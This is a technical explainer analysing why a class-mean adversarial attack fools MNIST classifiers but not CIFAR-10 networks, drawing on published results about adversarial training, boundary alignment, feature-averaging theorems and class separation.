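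An attacker making no queries would therefore have fooled these residual networks more often by adding random signs than by using the class means. Bhagoji and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that the difference between class means lines up with the normals to the decision boundaries better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### Does the smaller budget explain the gap?

The MNIST budget was almost ten times as large as the CIFAR-10 budget, which must account for some of the difference between the success rates. Bhagoji and colleagues describe the class-mean attack as quite effective on MNIST "at higher perturbation values", and with a budget of 0.03 it would presumably have succeeded much less often there too.

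But the budget can't be the whole explanation. A budget of 8 is enough to fool the CIFAR-10 networks on most images if the attacker picks the right signs. One gradient step fooled them on 83% to 94% of images, compared with 68% to 98% for the MNIST networks at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 budget is not obviously tighter than the MNIST budget. Pixel values are a poor way to compare budgets across datasets because a network's boundaries may lie much closer to the images in one dataset than in the other.

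The gradient step fooled Resnet-32 more often than Model A (82.6% against 69.2%), so Resnet-32 was, if anything, easier to fool at its budget. But the class-mean attack raised the error rate over clean error by 44 percentage points for Model A and by only 1.7 for Resnet-32.

The noise control also suggests that class means are less useful on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Noise and the class-mean attack had the same budget within each dataset, so a small budget handicaps both. If class means were equally useful on both datasets, the class-mean attack would probably keep some of its advantage over noise at a smaller $\varepsilon$, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than noise.

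When Bhagoji and colleagues plotted success against $\varepsilon$ for Resnet-32 on CIFAR-10, they found that noise outperforms the class-mean attack "considerably" as $\varepsilon$ increases. If the attack's direction were right and its step only too small, a larger budget should have let it catch up. Their largest CIFAR-10 budget, 28 out of 255 (about 0.11), is still well below the MNIST budget of 0.3, but a perturbation of 0.3 would ruin the photographs, so success there would mean little.

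### Targeted attacks

Targeted success rates are lower than untargeted ones in every case. With a random target, an attack that ignores the target should hit it by chance at one-ninth of its untargeted success rate, just as unmodified images are classified as the target at one-ninth of the clean error rate. Bhagoji and colleagues report no targeted results for noise, since it can't be directed at a class, but its expected targeted rate is also one-ninth of its untargeted rate.

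| Network | Doing nothing (expected) | Random noise (expected) | Class-mean attack | One gradient step (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 30.1 |
| MNIST, Model B | about 0.1 or less | 0.9 | 35.5 | 29.6 |
| MNIST, Model C | about 0.1 or less | 0.5 | 5.8 | 33.2 |
| MNIST, Model D | 0.3 | 4.3 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet-32 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet-28-10 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 28.0 |
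| CIFAR-10, simple network | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 43.8 |

On MNIST, the class-mean attack succeeds far more often than noise would. Even its worst result, 5.8% on Model C, is about 13 times the rate expected from noise. The perturbation steers a good share of digits to the class the attacker chose, so it must do more than disrupt the image.

The most striking result in the table is for Model B, where the class-mean attack hit the chosen target on 35.5% of images, more often than a single targeted gradient step with full access to the network. One speculative explanation is that a gradient is reliable only for very small changes, and 0.3 is a large step. The best direction at the original image may no longer be good by the end of the step, whereas the difference between class means points towards the target class as a whole. The result shows that the white-box gradient step is not an upper limit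 on attack success. Repeated small gradient steps hit the target on all of Model B's images.

On CIFAR-10, the attack hit its target on 12 of 1,000 images for Resnet-32, 9 for Resnet-28-10 and 26 for the simple network. Unchanged images would give about 8, 6 and 21 hits, and the excess of three to five is well within chance. Random noise would give about 22, 19 and 25, but with counts this low, it isn't certain that noise would beat the class-mean attack here as well. There is no sign that the perturbation moves photographs towards the target class.

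### Adversarially trained networks

Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked Model A and Resnet-32 after standard, ensemble and iterative adversarial training, with the same budgets during training as in the attack. These are the untargeted success rates in per cent, with the undefended networks for comparison:

| Network and training | Clean error | Random noise | Class-mean attack | One gradient step (white-box) |
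|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A, undefended | 0.8 | 8.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |
| Standard | 0.6 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Ensemble | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Iterative | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet-32, undefended | 7.6 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 82.6 |
| Standard | 7.9 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Ensemble | 8.3 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| Iterative | 20.9 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 48.3 |

On MNIST, adversarial training removed most of the attack's success. The class-mean attack raised the error rate of the undefended Model A by 44 points over its clean error, but raised that of the three defended versions by only 5.9, 1.2 and 2.3 points. None of the three had trained on class-mean perturbations, so the protection carried over from training on gradient-based ones. Bhagoji and colleagues report that the defended networks also made 12 or 64 passes through the training data, against 6 for the undefended one. Longer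 training alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. The class-mean attack still raised error more than noise did on all three, and with 10,000 images even the smallest of these differences is probably not due to chance.

On CIFAR-10, the class-mean attack's success rate rose from 9.3% on the undefended network to 22.9% after iterative adversarial training, but almost all of the rise came from higher error on clean images. The attack added 1.7 points to the clean error of the undefended network and 1.7, 1.8 and 2.0 points to that of the three defended networks. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to the attack's effect because the attack rarely caused errors even on the undefended network.

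Defense did reduce the effect of noise, which added 11.8 points for the undefended Resnet-32 but only 3.0, 2.1 and 0.5 points for the defended versions. On the defended versions, noise and the class-mean attack differ by at most about 1.5 points in either direction, which is too little to rank them with 1,000 images.

Oddly, the class-mean attack did better than a white-box gradient step against networks with standard adversarial training, with success rates of 6.5% versus 2.8% on MNIST and 9.6% versus 1.1% on CIFAR-10. The 1.1% is well below the network's 7.9% error on clean images, so the gradient step corrected most of the network's mistakes. Bhagoji and colleagues also found a higher success rate on this network at $\varepsilon = 4$ than at $\varepsilon = 8$. They suspect that the network had overfitted to perturbations of the exact size used in training.

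The wider problem is usually called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as a defence that leaves the decision boundaries roughly in place but damages the gradients an attacker would use to find them. The class-mean attack and random noise don't use gradients, so masking doesn't affect them. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, both overtook the gradient step as the budget grew. This supports including simple attacks when testing a defence, since a defence that stops a gradient step but not random noise is probably hiding its gradients. It doesn't make the class-mean attack a strong one, since repeated small gradient steps fooled the same CIFAR-10 network on every image and its MNIST counterpart on 79%.

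### Later tests

In the supplement to the 2018 conference version, Bhagoji and colleagues reprint the same rates for Models A and B and the two residual networks, but leave out Models C and D and the simple CIFAR-10 network. The attack did worst and best on the two omitted MNIST networks, so the supplement makes the results look more uniform than they were.

No published work appears to test the class-mean attack on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, or on newer designs such as vision transformers. The success rates above come from a handful of small 2017 networks, and nobody seems to have checked whether a more accurate CIFAR-10 classifier would be as insensitive to the direction between class means.

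Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in the same 28-by-28 greyscale format as MNIST, also seems to lack a published test. One would be particularly useful because an attacker could use the same pixel scale and range of budgets as on MNIST, which would avoid much of the difficulty of comparing digits with CIFAR-10 photographs.

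## Why does the direction between class means fool some classifiers and not others?

Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the gap between their MNIST and CIFAR-10 success rates to class-mean differences aligning better with boundary normals on MNIST. This is plausible, but they inferred the alignment from the success rates themselves. Without an independent measurement, describing the alignment as poor adds little to the observation that the attack failed.

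They had the gradients of all seven networks, so they could have measured alignment directly. For an image $x$, let $g$ be the gradient of $\phi_t - \phi_o$, the target class's logit minus the original class's logit, and let $\Delta = \mu_t - \mu_o$ as before. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot \Delta}{\|g\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_2}$$

A cosine of 1 means the class-mean attack pushes in the best possible L2 direction, and 0 means its push has no first-order effect. Tramèr and colleagues measured 0.55, an angle of about 57 degrees, for a linear classifier of MNIST 3s and 7s. This appears to be the only published value in pixel space, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a CIFAR-10 network.

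### How much alignment does an attack need?

An alignment of 0.55 is very high in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Two random directions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images typically have an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.036.

Another result from Tramèr and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how closely a perturbation must align with the gradient to fool a network. They searched for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that each fool the network. Suppose a perturbation needs an alignment of at least $\alpha$ to work. The squared alignments of mutually perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ such directions exist. With an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44 successful directions per image for a fully connected MNIST network and 15 for a convolutional one. Setting $1/\alpha^2$ equal to these averages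 gives a required alignment of about 0.15 for the fully connected network and 0.26 for the convolutional one.

These figures are rough because they are averages over images and the formula treats the network as linear near each image. Still, they suggest that a class-mean perturbation can succeed on MNIST even when it is far from optimal. They also fit the earlier finding that fully connected networks were the easiest to fool with class means.

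### The effect on a linear score

The L∞ attack keeps only the signs of $\Delta$, so its effect needs a slightly different measure. Take a linear score $w \cdot x + b$ that favours the target class when it is high. The class-mean attack raises this score by

$$\varepsilon\, w \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta)$$

and the best L∞ attack, which uses the signs of $w$ itself, raises it by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. The ratio of the two is the attack's efficiency. It depends on how often $w$ and $\Delta$ have the same sign, with each pixel counted in proportion to the size of its weight. If the signs agree on pixels that hold 90% of the total weight, the other 10% push the wrong way and the efficiency is 80%. If they agree on only half of the weight, the pushes cancel and the attack achieves nothing.

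When the weights have similar sizes, random signs have an efficiency of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in either direction. That is 3.6% for the 784 values of an MNIST image and 1.8% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. So if CIFAR-10 networks were linear, an attack that did worse than noise would have to be almost perpendicular to the gradient. They aren't linear, and noise can cross any of nine boundaries while the class-mean attack aims at one, so the comparison doesn't determine the real alignment. It does show that the class means must carry very little information about the network.

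### Why correlated pixels turn the boundary away from the means

An accurate classifier may have good reasons to ignore the direction between the class means. The simplest case in which to see this is one where the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a separate mean for each class but the same within-class covariance $\Sigma$. This is a matrix that records how much each pixel varies around the class mean and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Subtracting the logarithms of the two densities gives

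$$\log\frac{p_t(x)}{p_o(x)} = \Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(x - \frac{\mu_o + \mu_t}{2}\right)$$

The terms quadratic in $x$ cancel because both classes have the same $\Sigma$. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate possible classifier chooses $t$ whenever this expression is positive. Its weights are therefore $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$.

If the pixels vary independently and by equal amounts, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales $\Delta$. This gives the nearest-mean classifier, and the class-mean attack is optimal against it. Correlations between pixels make $w$ point in a different direction from $\Delta$.

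Take two pixels, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let $\Delta = (0.2, 0.1)$. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 0.11 \\ -0.08 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second pixel is brighter on average in the target class, yet its weight is negative. The class-mean attack brightens both pixels and moves the score by $0.11 - 0.08 = 0.03$ per unit of budget. The best attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which moves the score by 0.19. The class-mean attack's efficiency is therefore $0.03/0.19$, or about 16%. If a CIFAR-10 network behaved like this, a class-mean attack with a budget of 8 would move the score no further than the best attack with a budget of 1.3.

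The negative weight makes sense once we replace the two pixels with their sum and their difference. The sum changes by 0.3 between the classes, with a standard deviation of 1.95 within each class. The difference changes by only 0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.45. The ratio of change to standard deviation is therefore higher for the difference (0.22) than for the sum (0.15). A good classifier relies mostly on the difference, or contrast, between the two pixels, while the attack mostly changes their sum, or overall brightness.

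Some of the loss comes from taking signs. An L2 attack that keeps the proportions of $\Delta$ achieves 46% of the best L2 effect in this example. In the Gaussian model, it also always raises the target's score, because $\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ is always positive. The L∞ attack can lower that score. If the second pixel has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the correlation stays at 0.9, and $\Delta = (0.2, 0.05)$, the best weights are proportional to $(0.0275, -0.04)$. The L∞ attack brightens both pixels equally, which lowers the target's score and makes the image look more like the original class to this classifier.

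Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated in this way, since they usually show the same surface. MNIST pixels are correlated too, because strokes are several pixels wide. This may be why even the linear classifier of 3s and 7s had an alignment of only 0.55. We can't predict from the Gaussian model how much worse the problem is on CIFAR-10. That depends on whether $\Delta$ lies in directions where images of the same class vary a lot, as in the two-pixel example, or in directions where they hardly vary.

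### What is left after averaging photographs

A nearest-mean classifier is a quick way to check how well class means distinguish the classes in a dataset. It labels most MNIST digits correctly. Voráček and Hein pointed out that classifiers based on pixel distances are not competitive on CIFAR-10. The nearest-mean classifier is about the crudest of these, since it only compares a photograph with ten blurred averages.

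But high nearest-mean accuracy doesn't guarantee good alignment. Suppose the means in the two-pixel example were ten times as far apart, at $\Delta = (2, 1)$. A nearest-mean classifier would then be right about 80% of the time, and the best classifier about 91%. The direction of $w$ would not change, so the L∞ attack's efficiency against the best classifier would still be 16%. Low nearest-mean accuracy is more informative, because a classifier that does far better must be using information that the means don't contain.

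Class means of photographs lose mainly the shape of objects. Averaging many images of the same object in different positions blurs it. If a bright line two pixels wide is equally likely to be in any of 16 positions, the average shows a band with only an eighth of the line's brightness. Averaging horses that face left with horses that face right leaves no clear head at either end. The contrast at a horse's outline can cancel completely, because a dark horse on pale grass has the opposite contrast to a pale horse on dark grass. MNIST mostly avoids these problems because its digits are aligned, so their strokes overlap, and are all bright on black.

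Averaging preserves features much better when they don't depend on position. If ships often appear against blue water and deer against green or brown land, the two class means will differ in colour over large areas. The difference between two CIFAR-10 class means may therefore consist mostly of broad shifts in brightness and colour. Taking signs would turn this difference into a few large patches. Within each patch, all the values in a given colour channel would move in the same direction by 8 out of 255.

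An accurate network could easily tolerate such a change. Photographs of the same class differ far more than this in lighting, so overall brightness is a poor clue to the class. Convolutional layers can also discard brightness easily, because a filter whose weights add up to zero gives the same output when every pixel under it brightens by the same amount. The perturbation would change such a filter's output only at the edges of the patches.

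This is still a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test. A researcher could split each class-mean difference into its average colour shift and the remaining pattern, then attack with each part separately at the same budget. They could also measure how much a network's logits change when every pixel brightens by 8. The hypothesis would look much stronger if uniform brightening and the class-mean attack both had almost no effect but an attack with finer patterns worked.

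### Which directions matter to a trained network

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) provide the closest available evidence in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They measured how far images lie from the decision boundary in different directions, which they took from the discrete cosine transform rather than from class means. The transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies (smooth changes across the whole image) to high frequencies (rapid changes from one pixel to the next). For each band of frequencies, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation within that band that changed the label.

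On MNIST and ImageNet, small low-frequency perturbations were enough to fool the network, but high-frequency ones had to be much larger. On CIFAR-10, the required size varied far less with frequency, which suggests that the network there relied on features across the whole range of frequencies.

This could explain why the class-mean attack did better than noise on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. On MNIST, most of that energy goes into directions that have little effect on the network's output, while the difference between two average digits is smooth and puts most of its energy where the boundary is close. On CIFAR-10, the class means have lost their fine detail, so a perturbation built from them contains little at high frequencies, where the network has boundaries that noise can reach. However, a smooth perturbation can still have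 the wrong pattern and point in the wrong direction.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested each dataset with a different kind of network, so the networks rather than the data might have caused the contrast. To check, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained the networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances largely moved to the high frequencies along with the information. The effect was less obvious on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if its distances were already fairly even.

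Another experiment on CIFAR-10 shows that the network's high-frequency boundaries depend on the training images. The researchers removed the high frequencies from the training set, keeping only a 16-by-16 block of the 32-by-32 frequency patterns. A network trained on these smoothed images became insensitive to high-frequency perturbations, but its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only about 3 percentage points. A network trained on the original images was only 27% accurate on smoothed images, so it relied on fine detail even though training without that detail lowers accuracy only slightly.

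An attacker could test the frequency explanation on a network trained on smoothed CIFAR-10 images. If the explanation is right, random noise should be much less effective against this network than against one trained on the original images, while the class-mean attack should be at least as effective.

Adversarial training already provides a rough version of this test. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it pushed boundaries further away in all frequency bands, but most in the high ones. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it removed most of the effect of noise but made no measurable difference to the class-mean attack. The two studies used different networks and perturbation limits, but their results are consistent.

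### When the data rather than the network decides

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that networks are sensitive in some directions and not others because they create boundaries only along *discriminative directions*, those in which the training data differ between classes in a way the network can use. They demonstrated this by training a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 artificial points in 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the label and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 when the search could use all 99 others, and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace of those others.

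In that dataset the informative direction is also the direction between the class means, because the noise averages out to zero. The class-mean attack would be exactly right. In another of their datasets it would not be. Here two directions carry information:

- Along direction 1, every point of one class has the value $+s$ and every point of the other has $-s$.
- Along direction 2, the classes alternate. One class has the values −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and the other has −50, −30, −10, 10, 30 and 50.

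The remaining 98 directions are noise. For $s$ below 0.2, the trained network barely used direction 1 and separated the classes by their alternating pattern along direction 2. Above 0.5, it used direction 1 alone, and the change was abrupt. Its test accuracy was 100% in both cases, and different random starting weights gave the same result.

The class means differ by 10 along direction 2 and by $2s$ along direction 1, so as $s$ rises from 0.1 to 1, the direction between them turns by only about 10 degrees, while the normal to the boundary turns by almost 90. If the boundaries lie midway between the classes, an attacker who follows the class means needs a step of about 5 in both cases. With $s = 0.1$, that is close to the shortest step that works along the direction the network uses. With $s = 1$, a step of 1 along direction 1 would be enough. So an attacker who knows the class means exactly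 still can't work out from them which of the available clues a network has learned.

### Conditions for class means to work, and a counterexample

Tramèr and colleagues took a more formal approach and asked what must be true of the data and the network for a class-mean perturbation to succeed. They treat any two-class network as a feature map followed by a linear classifier:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

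In this formula, $\phi(x)$ stands for everything the network computes before its last layer, not for the logits. For a linear classifier, $\phi(x)$ is the image itself. For a quadratic classifier, it also contains the products of pairs of pixels.

Their result needs two conditions. The weights $w$ must be reasonably well aligned with the difference between the class means *in feature space*, meaning the averages of $\phi(x)$ for each class. The cosine between them, $a$, has to be much larger than the network's error rate. The network must also carry the perturbation through to its features without turning it too far. If $r$ is the pixel perturbation and $\delta_\phi$ is half the difference between the class means in feature space, then

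$$\phi(x + r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

where $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$ has the same length as $\delta_\phi$ and is at right angles to it. The useful part, $\alpha$, has to outweigh the stray part, $\beta$. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the exact requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}(-y\alpha) \geq 1 + \frac{1-a}{a}\,\mathbb{E}(|\beta|)$$

For a linear classifier, $\beta$ is zero and the requirement reduces to a step at least half as long as the distance between the class means. This matches the earlier estimate. For a network, better alignment $a$ allows more stray movement in the attack. The theorem guarantees only that the attack fools the classifier with some probability above zero.

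All four of Tramèr and colleagues' classifiers of 3s and 7s satisfied the alignment condition, with alignments of 0.55 for the linear classifier, 0.51 for the quadratic one, 0.68 for the fully connected network and 0.79 for the convolutional network. The convolutional network was the hardest to fool despite having the best alignment in feature space. It was the only one that failed the other condition, because its layers turned the class-mean perturbation too far from the class-mean direction in feature space. They note that their bounds are loose, so failing this condition didn't make the network immune to the attack.

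A perturbation built from pixel averages can fail even when a network's last layer lines up almost perfectly with the class means of its own features, because the perturbation may not produce the right change in those features. This could easily happen in CIFAR-10 networks, which have many layers between the pixels and the features. Measuring the alignment between $g$ and $\Delta$ in pixel space would account for both the change in the features and the last layer's response to it, at least for small perturbations.

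On MNIST, different kinds of classifier also put their boundaries in similar places. Tramèr and colleagues moved each digit towards the nearest test image of another class and recorded where the label changed. For logistic regression, the label changed after an average distance of about 4, and the boundaries of a support vector machine and a neural network were less than 1 away from that point. When boundaries are this close together, a direction that depends only on the data has a good chance of fooling all the classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues also found close boundaries on the DREBIN malware data, but they didn't test photographs.

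They then built a dataset on which this agreement does not hold. Starting with the 3s and 7s, they allowed pixels to take negative values and altered two pixels in the centre of every image. These two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The sign of their product therefore determines the label, but neither pixel alone helps predict it. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, which no linear classifier can use.

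On the original digits, perturbations computed from the gradient of either the linear or the quadratic classifier fooled the other more than 60% of the time. On the altered digits, they didn't transfer at all. The linear classifier still relied on the strokes, so ordinary gradient perturbations fooled it. The quadratic classifier relied on the product, and flipping signs at the centre fooled it. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both classifiers.

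Tramèr and colleagues designed this to show that adversarial examples need not transfer between classifiers, but it is also a problem for the class-mean attack. If positive and negative values are equally common at each of the two pixels, both classes have a mean of zero there, so the attack would not change the pixels on which the quadratic classifier depends. Class means average each pixel separately, so they don't capture a clue that consists purely of a relation between pixels.

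Photographs have no mark like this at their centre, but an outline that may be light against dark or dark against light has much the same structure. The relation between neighbouring pixels identifies the edge, and the average value of each pixel is little help. A network that recognises horses by their outlines would be using information that the class means lack.

### Networks that provably learn the class means

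For some kinds of data, mathematicians have proved that training leads a network to the direction between class means. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies a two-layer network trained on $k$ clusters of data in $d$ dimensions, where each cluster belongs entirely to one of two classes. The network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

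They proved that, with high probability over the choice of training set, a single perturbation fools the trained network on nearly every new example:

$$z = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\,\mu_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, $y_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on its class, and $\eta$ sets the length of $z$. The attacker subtracts $z$ from examples of the positive class and adds it to examples of the negative class. If both classes have equally many clusters, $z$ points exactly along the difference between the class means, so the attack is the L2 class-mean attack. If one class has three times as many clusters as the other and the centres are at right angles, the cosine between $z$ and that difference is still 0.87.

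The result depends on several assumptions:

- The cluster centres all have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly at right angles to one another, which limits how many clusters there can be.
- Within each cluster, the data vary equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate.
- Each class has at least a fixed share of the clusters, and the training set is large enough to include examples from all of them.
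- Training uses the logistic or exponential loss, takes infinitesimally small steps, and reaches a small enough training loss to classify every training example correctly. It then continues until the direction of the weights settles.

The number of units in the network doesn't matter. Nor does the theorem depend directly on the starting weights.

The perturbation $z$ is surprisingly short. Its length is only of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, while the clusters are a distance of order $\sqrt{d}$ apart. Frei and colleagues construct a network of the same type that is robust to any perturbation up to $\sqrt{d}/8$. In their network, each cluster has its own unit, which is active only near that cluster, so a perturbation has to act on that one unit. Training produces a different network, which responds to all $k$ cluster directions at once, so small movements along each of them add up to a large effect.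 A nearest-neighbour classifier on tight clusters would resist such a perturbation, so the weakness comes from how the network learns and not from the data alone.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identified what the network learns in a similar setting. Each unit for the positive class ends up with weights close to a multiple of the average of all the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative class. They call this feature averaging. The learned network is then approximately proportional to

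$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+}\mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-}\mu_j \cdot x\Big)$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the clusters of the two classes. At the centre of a positive cluster, the first term is $d$ and the second is zero. Moving a distance $\tau$ along the class-mean direction, with equally many clusters in each class, changes the result to $d - \tau\sqrt{kd}$. It reaches zero at $\tau = \sqrt{d/k}$, exactly half the distance between the two class means. With 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters, the attack needs a length of 17.5, although the cluster centres are 78 apart. As the number of clusters grows, the class means move closer together and the attack gets cheaper, while the clusters stay just as far apart.

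Li and colleagues make some stricter assumptions. They require cluster centres exactly at right angles, a fixed second layer in the network, tiny initial weights and training steps, and a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. But their proof covers ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps. They still saw averaging in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, far fewer dimensions than the tenth power suggests.

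They also show that more detailed labels can prevent this vulnerability. When they trained a similar network to name the cluster instead of the class, each unit learned a single cluster centre, and grouping the network's answers back into two classes gave a classifier that resisted perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because a network can name the clusters correctly and still be easy to fool. They constructed such a network, but gradient descent happens to avoid that solution.

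### Why the theorems don't rescue the attack on CIFAR-10

The class-mean attack's failure on CIFAR-10 doesn't contradict these theorems, because the dataset breaks their assumptions. The theorems might seem to predict success there because a class such as "horse" surely contains many clusters under one label, and feature averaging occurs in that situation.

The assumption about variation within clusters probably matters most. Equal variation in all directions means that pixels within a cluster are uncorrelated. Differences between clusters of the same class add some correlation, but if the centres have equal lengths and are at right angles, that variation is perpendicular to the difference between the class means. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ then only rescales $\Delta$, so the problem in the two-pixel example does not arise. In effect, the assumptions rule out the main reason a good classifier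 would use a direction other than $\Delta$.

Another, easier way to check whether a real dataset fits the theory is to measure how well nearest-mean classification does on it. Frei and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the sign of $\sum_j y_j\,\mu_j \cdot x$ gives the correct label with high probability. With balanced classes and perpendicular centres, this rule is the nearest-mean classifier. Nearest-mean classification does badly on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 can't be close to this balanced version of the theory. MNIST is much closer, though not a perfect fit.

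Li and colleagues found feature averaging on CIFAR-10 in features from a trained network rather than in pixels. They took a residual network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only this new part. When they merged the ten classes into two groups of five, the new part's weights lined up about equally with the average features of all five classes in a group. When they used the original ten labels, each set of weights lined up mainly with the average of its own class. These features are the outputs of the residual network's second-to-last layer, so an attacker without access to the network can't compute their averages. The experiment supports the theory for the last stage of a network, but it didn't test whether pixel averages point towards the network's boundaries.

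They also trained complete residual networks on both datasets, with either two labels or ten, and compared the resulting two-way classifiers. For MNIST, the two labels were odd and even. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust to gradient-based L2 attacks on both datasets. Nobody appears to have tried the class-mean attack on these networks. If the theory is right, an MNIST network trained only with the labels "odd" and "even" should be especially vulnerable to a perturbation along the difference between the mean image of the odd digits and the mean image of the even digits, even though neither mean looks like a digit.

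## Which other properties of a dataset affect how easily its classifiers are attacked?

The direction between class means matters only to an attacker who relies on it. An attacker with a better direction, such as one computed from the network's gradient, may succeed on a dataset where class means are useless. Any attack's success rate also depends on how far apart the classes are, how many pixels an image has and how bright or dark those pixels usually are.

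Researchers can measure most of these properties without training a classifier. But to show that a property causes vulnerability, they have to change that property and retrain the classifier, and few experiments do this. Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 isn't enough, because the two datasets differ in all of these properties.

### How far apart the classes are

If two classes contain nearly identical images, a tiny change is enough to turn one into the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) examines whether real datasets contain such images. The paper calls a dataset $r$-separated if any two images with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. The table gives the smallest L∞ distances it found between such images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the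 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In every dataset, the distance between classes is more than twice the typical perturbation budget.

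Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust. Their classifier gives each image the label of the class that contains the closest possible image. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each of these distances by less than $r$, so the image stays closer to its own class. On the MNIST training images, this works for budgets up to about 0.37, which includes the budget of 0.3 used in the class-mean experiments. On CIFAR-10, it works up to about 0.106, more than three times the usual budget of 8 out of 255.

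The proof requires knowing every image that could ever belong to each class, which nobody does. It shows that the distance between classes doesn't force classifiers to be vulnerable, but it doesn't show how to train a robust one.

The separation between classes is also a poor guide to which dataset is harder to defend. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui et al., 2019) reports that adversarial training gives 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, but only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Separation would predict the opposite, because the MNIST budget is 41% of the smallest distance between classes and the CIFAR-10 budget is only 15%.

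The L∞ distance between two images depends only on the pixel where they differ most. Two almost identical digits are far apart by this measure if one has a white pixel where the other has a black one. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so they can be far apart without having very different shapes.

### The fewest errors any classifier can make

Some datasets have images of different classes close together, and an attacker with a large enough budget can make even well-separated classes overlap. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate, from the images alone, how many errors an attacker can force on any classifier.

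If two images of different classes are no more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between them. A classifier has to give that image a single label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. An image can belong to several such pairs, and counting all of them would count some errors twice. The calculation therefore uses the largest set of pairs in which no image appears more than once.

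Suppose each image is a single pixel and the budget is 0.1. The images in class A have values 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and those in class B have values 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. Three pairs are within 0.2 of each other, which is twice the budget: 0.30 with 0.45, 0.50 with 0.45, and 0.50 with 0.60. The second pair shares an image with each of the others, but the first and third have no image in common, so the attacker can use both to force at least two errors in six images, or 33%.

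A classifier that labels images below 0.45 as A and the rest as B makes only those two errors, because no allowed change can move any of the other four images across 0.45. Without an attacker, a more complicated classifier could label all six correctly. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved that the best possible classifier for two classes always achieves the bound.

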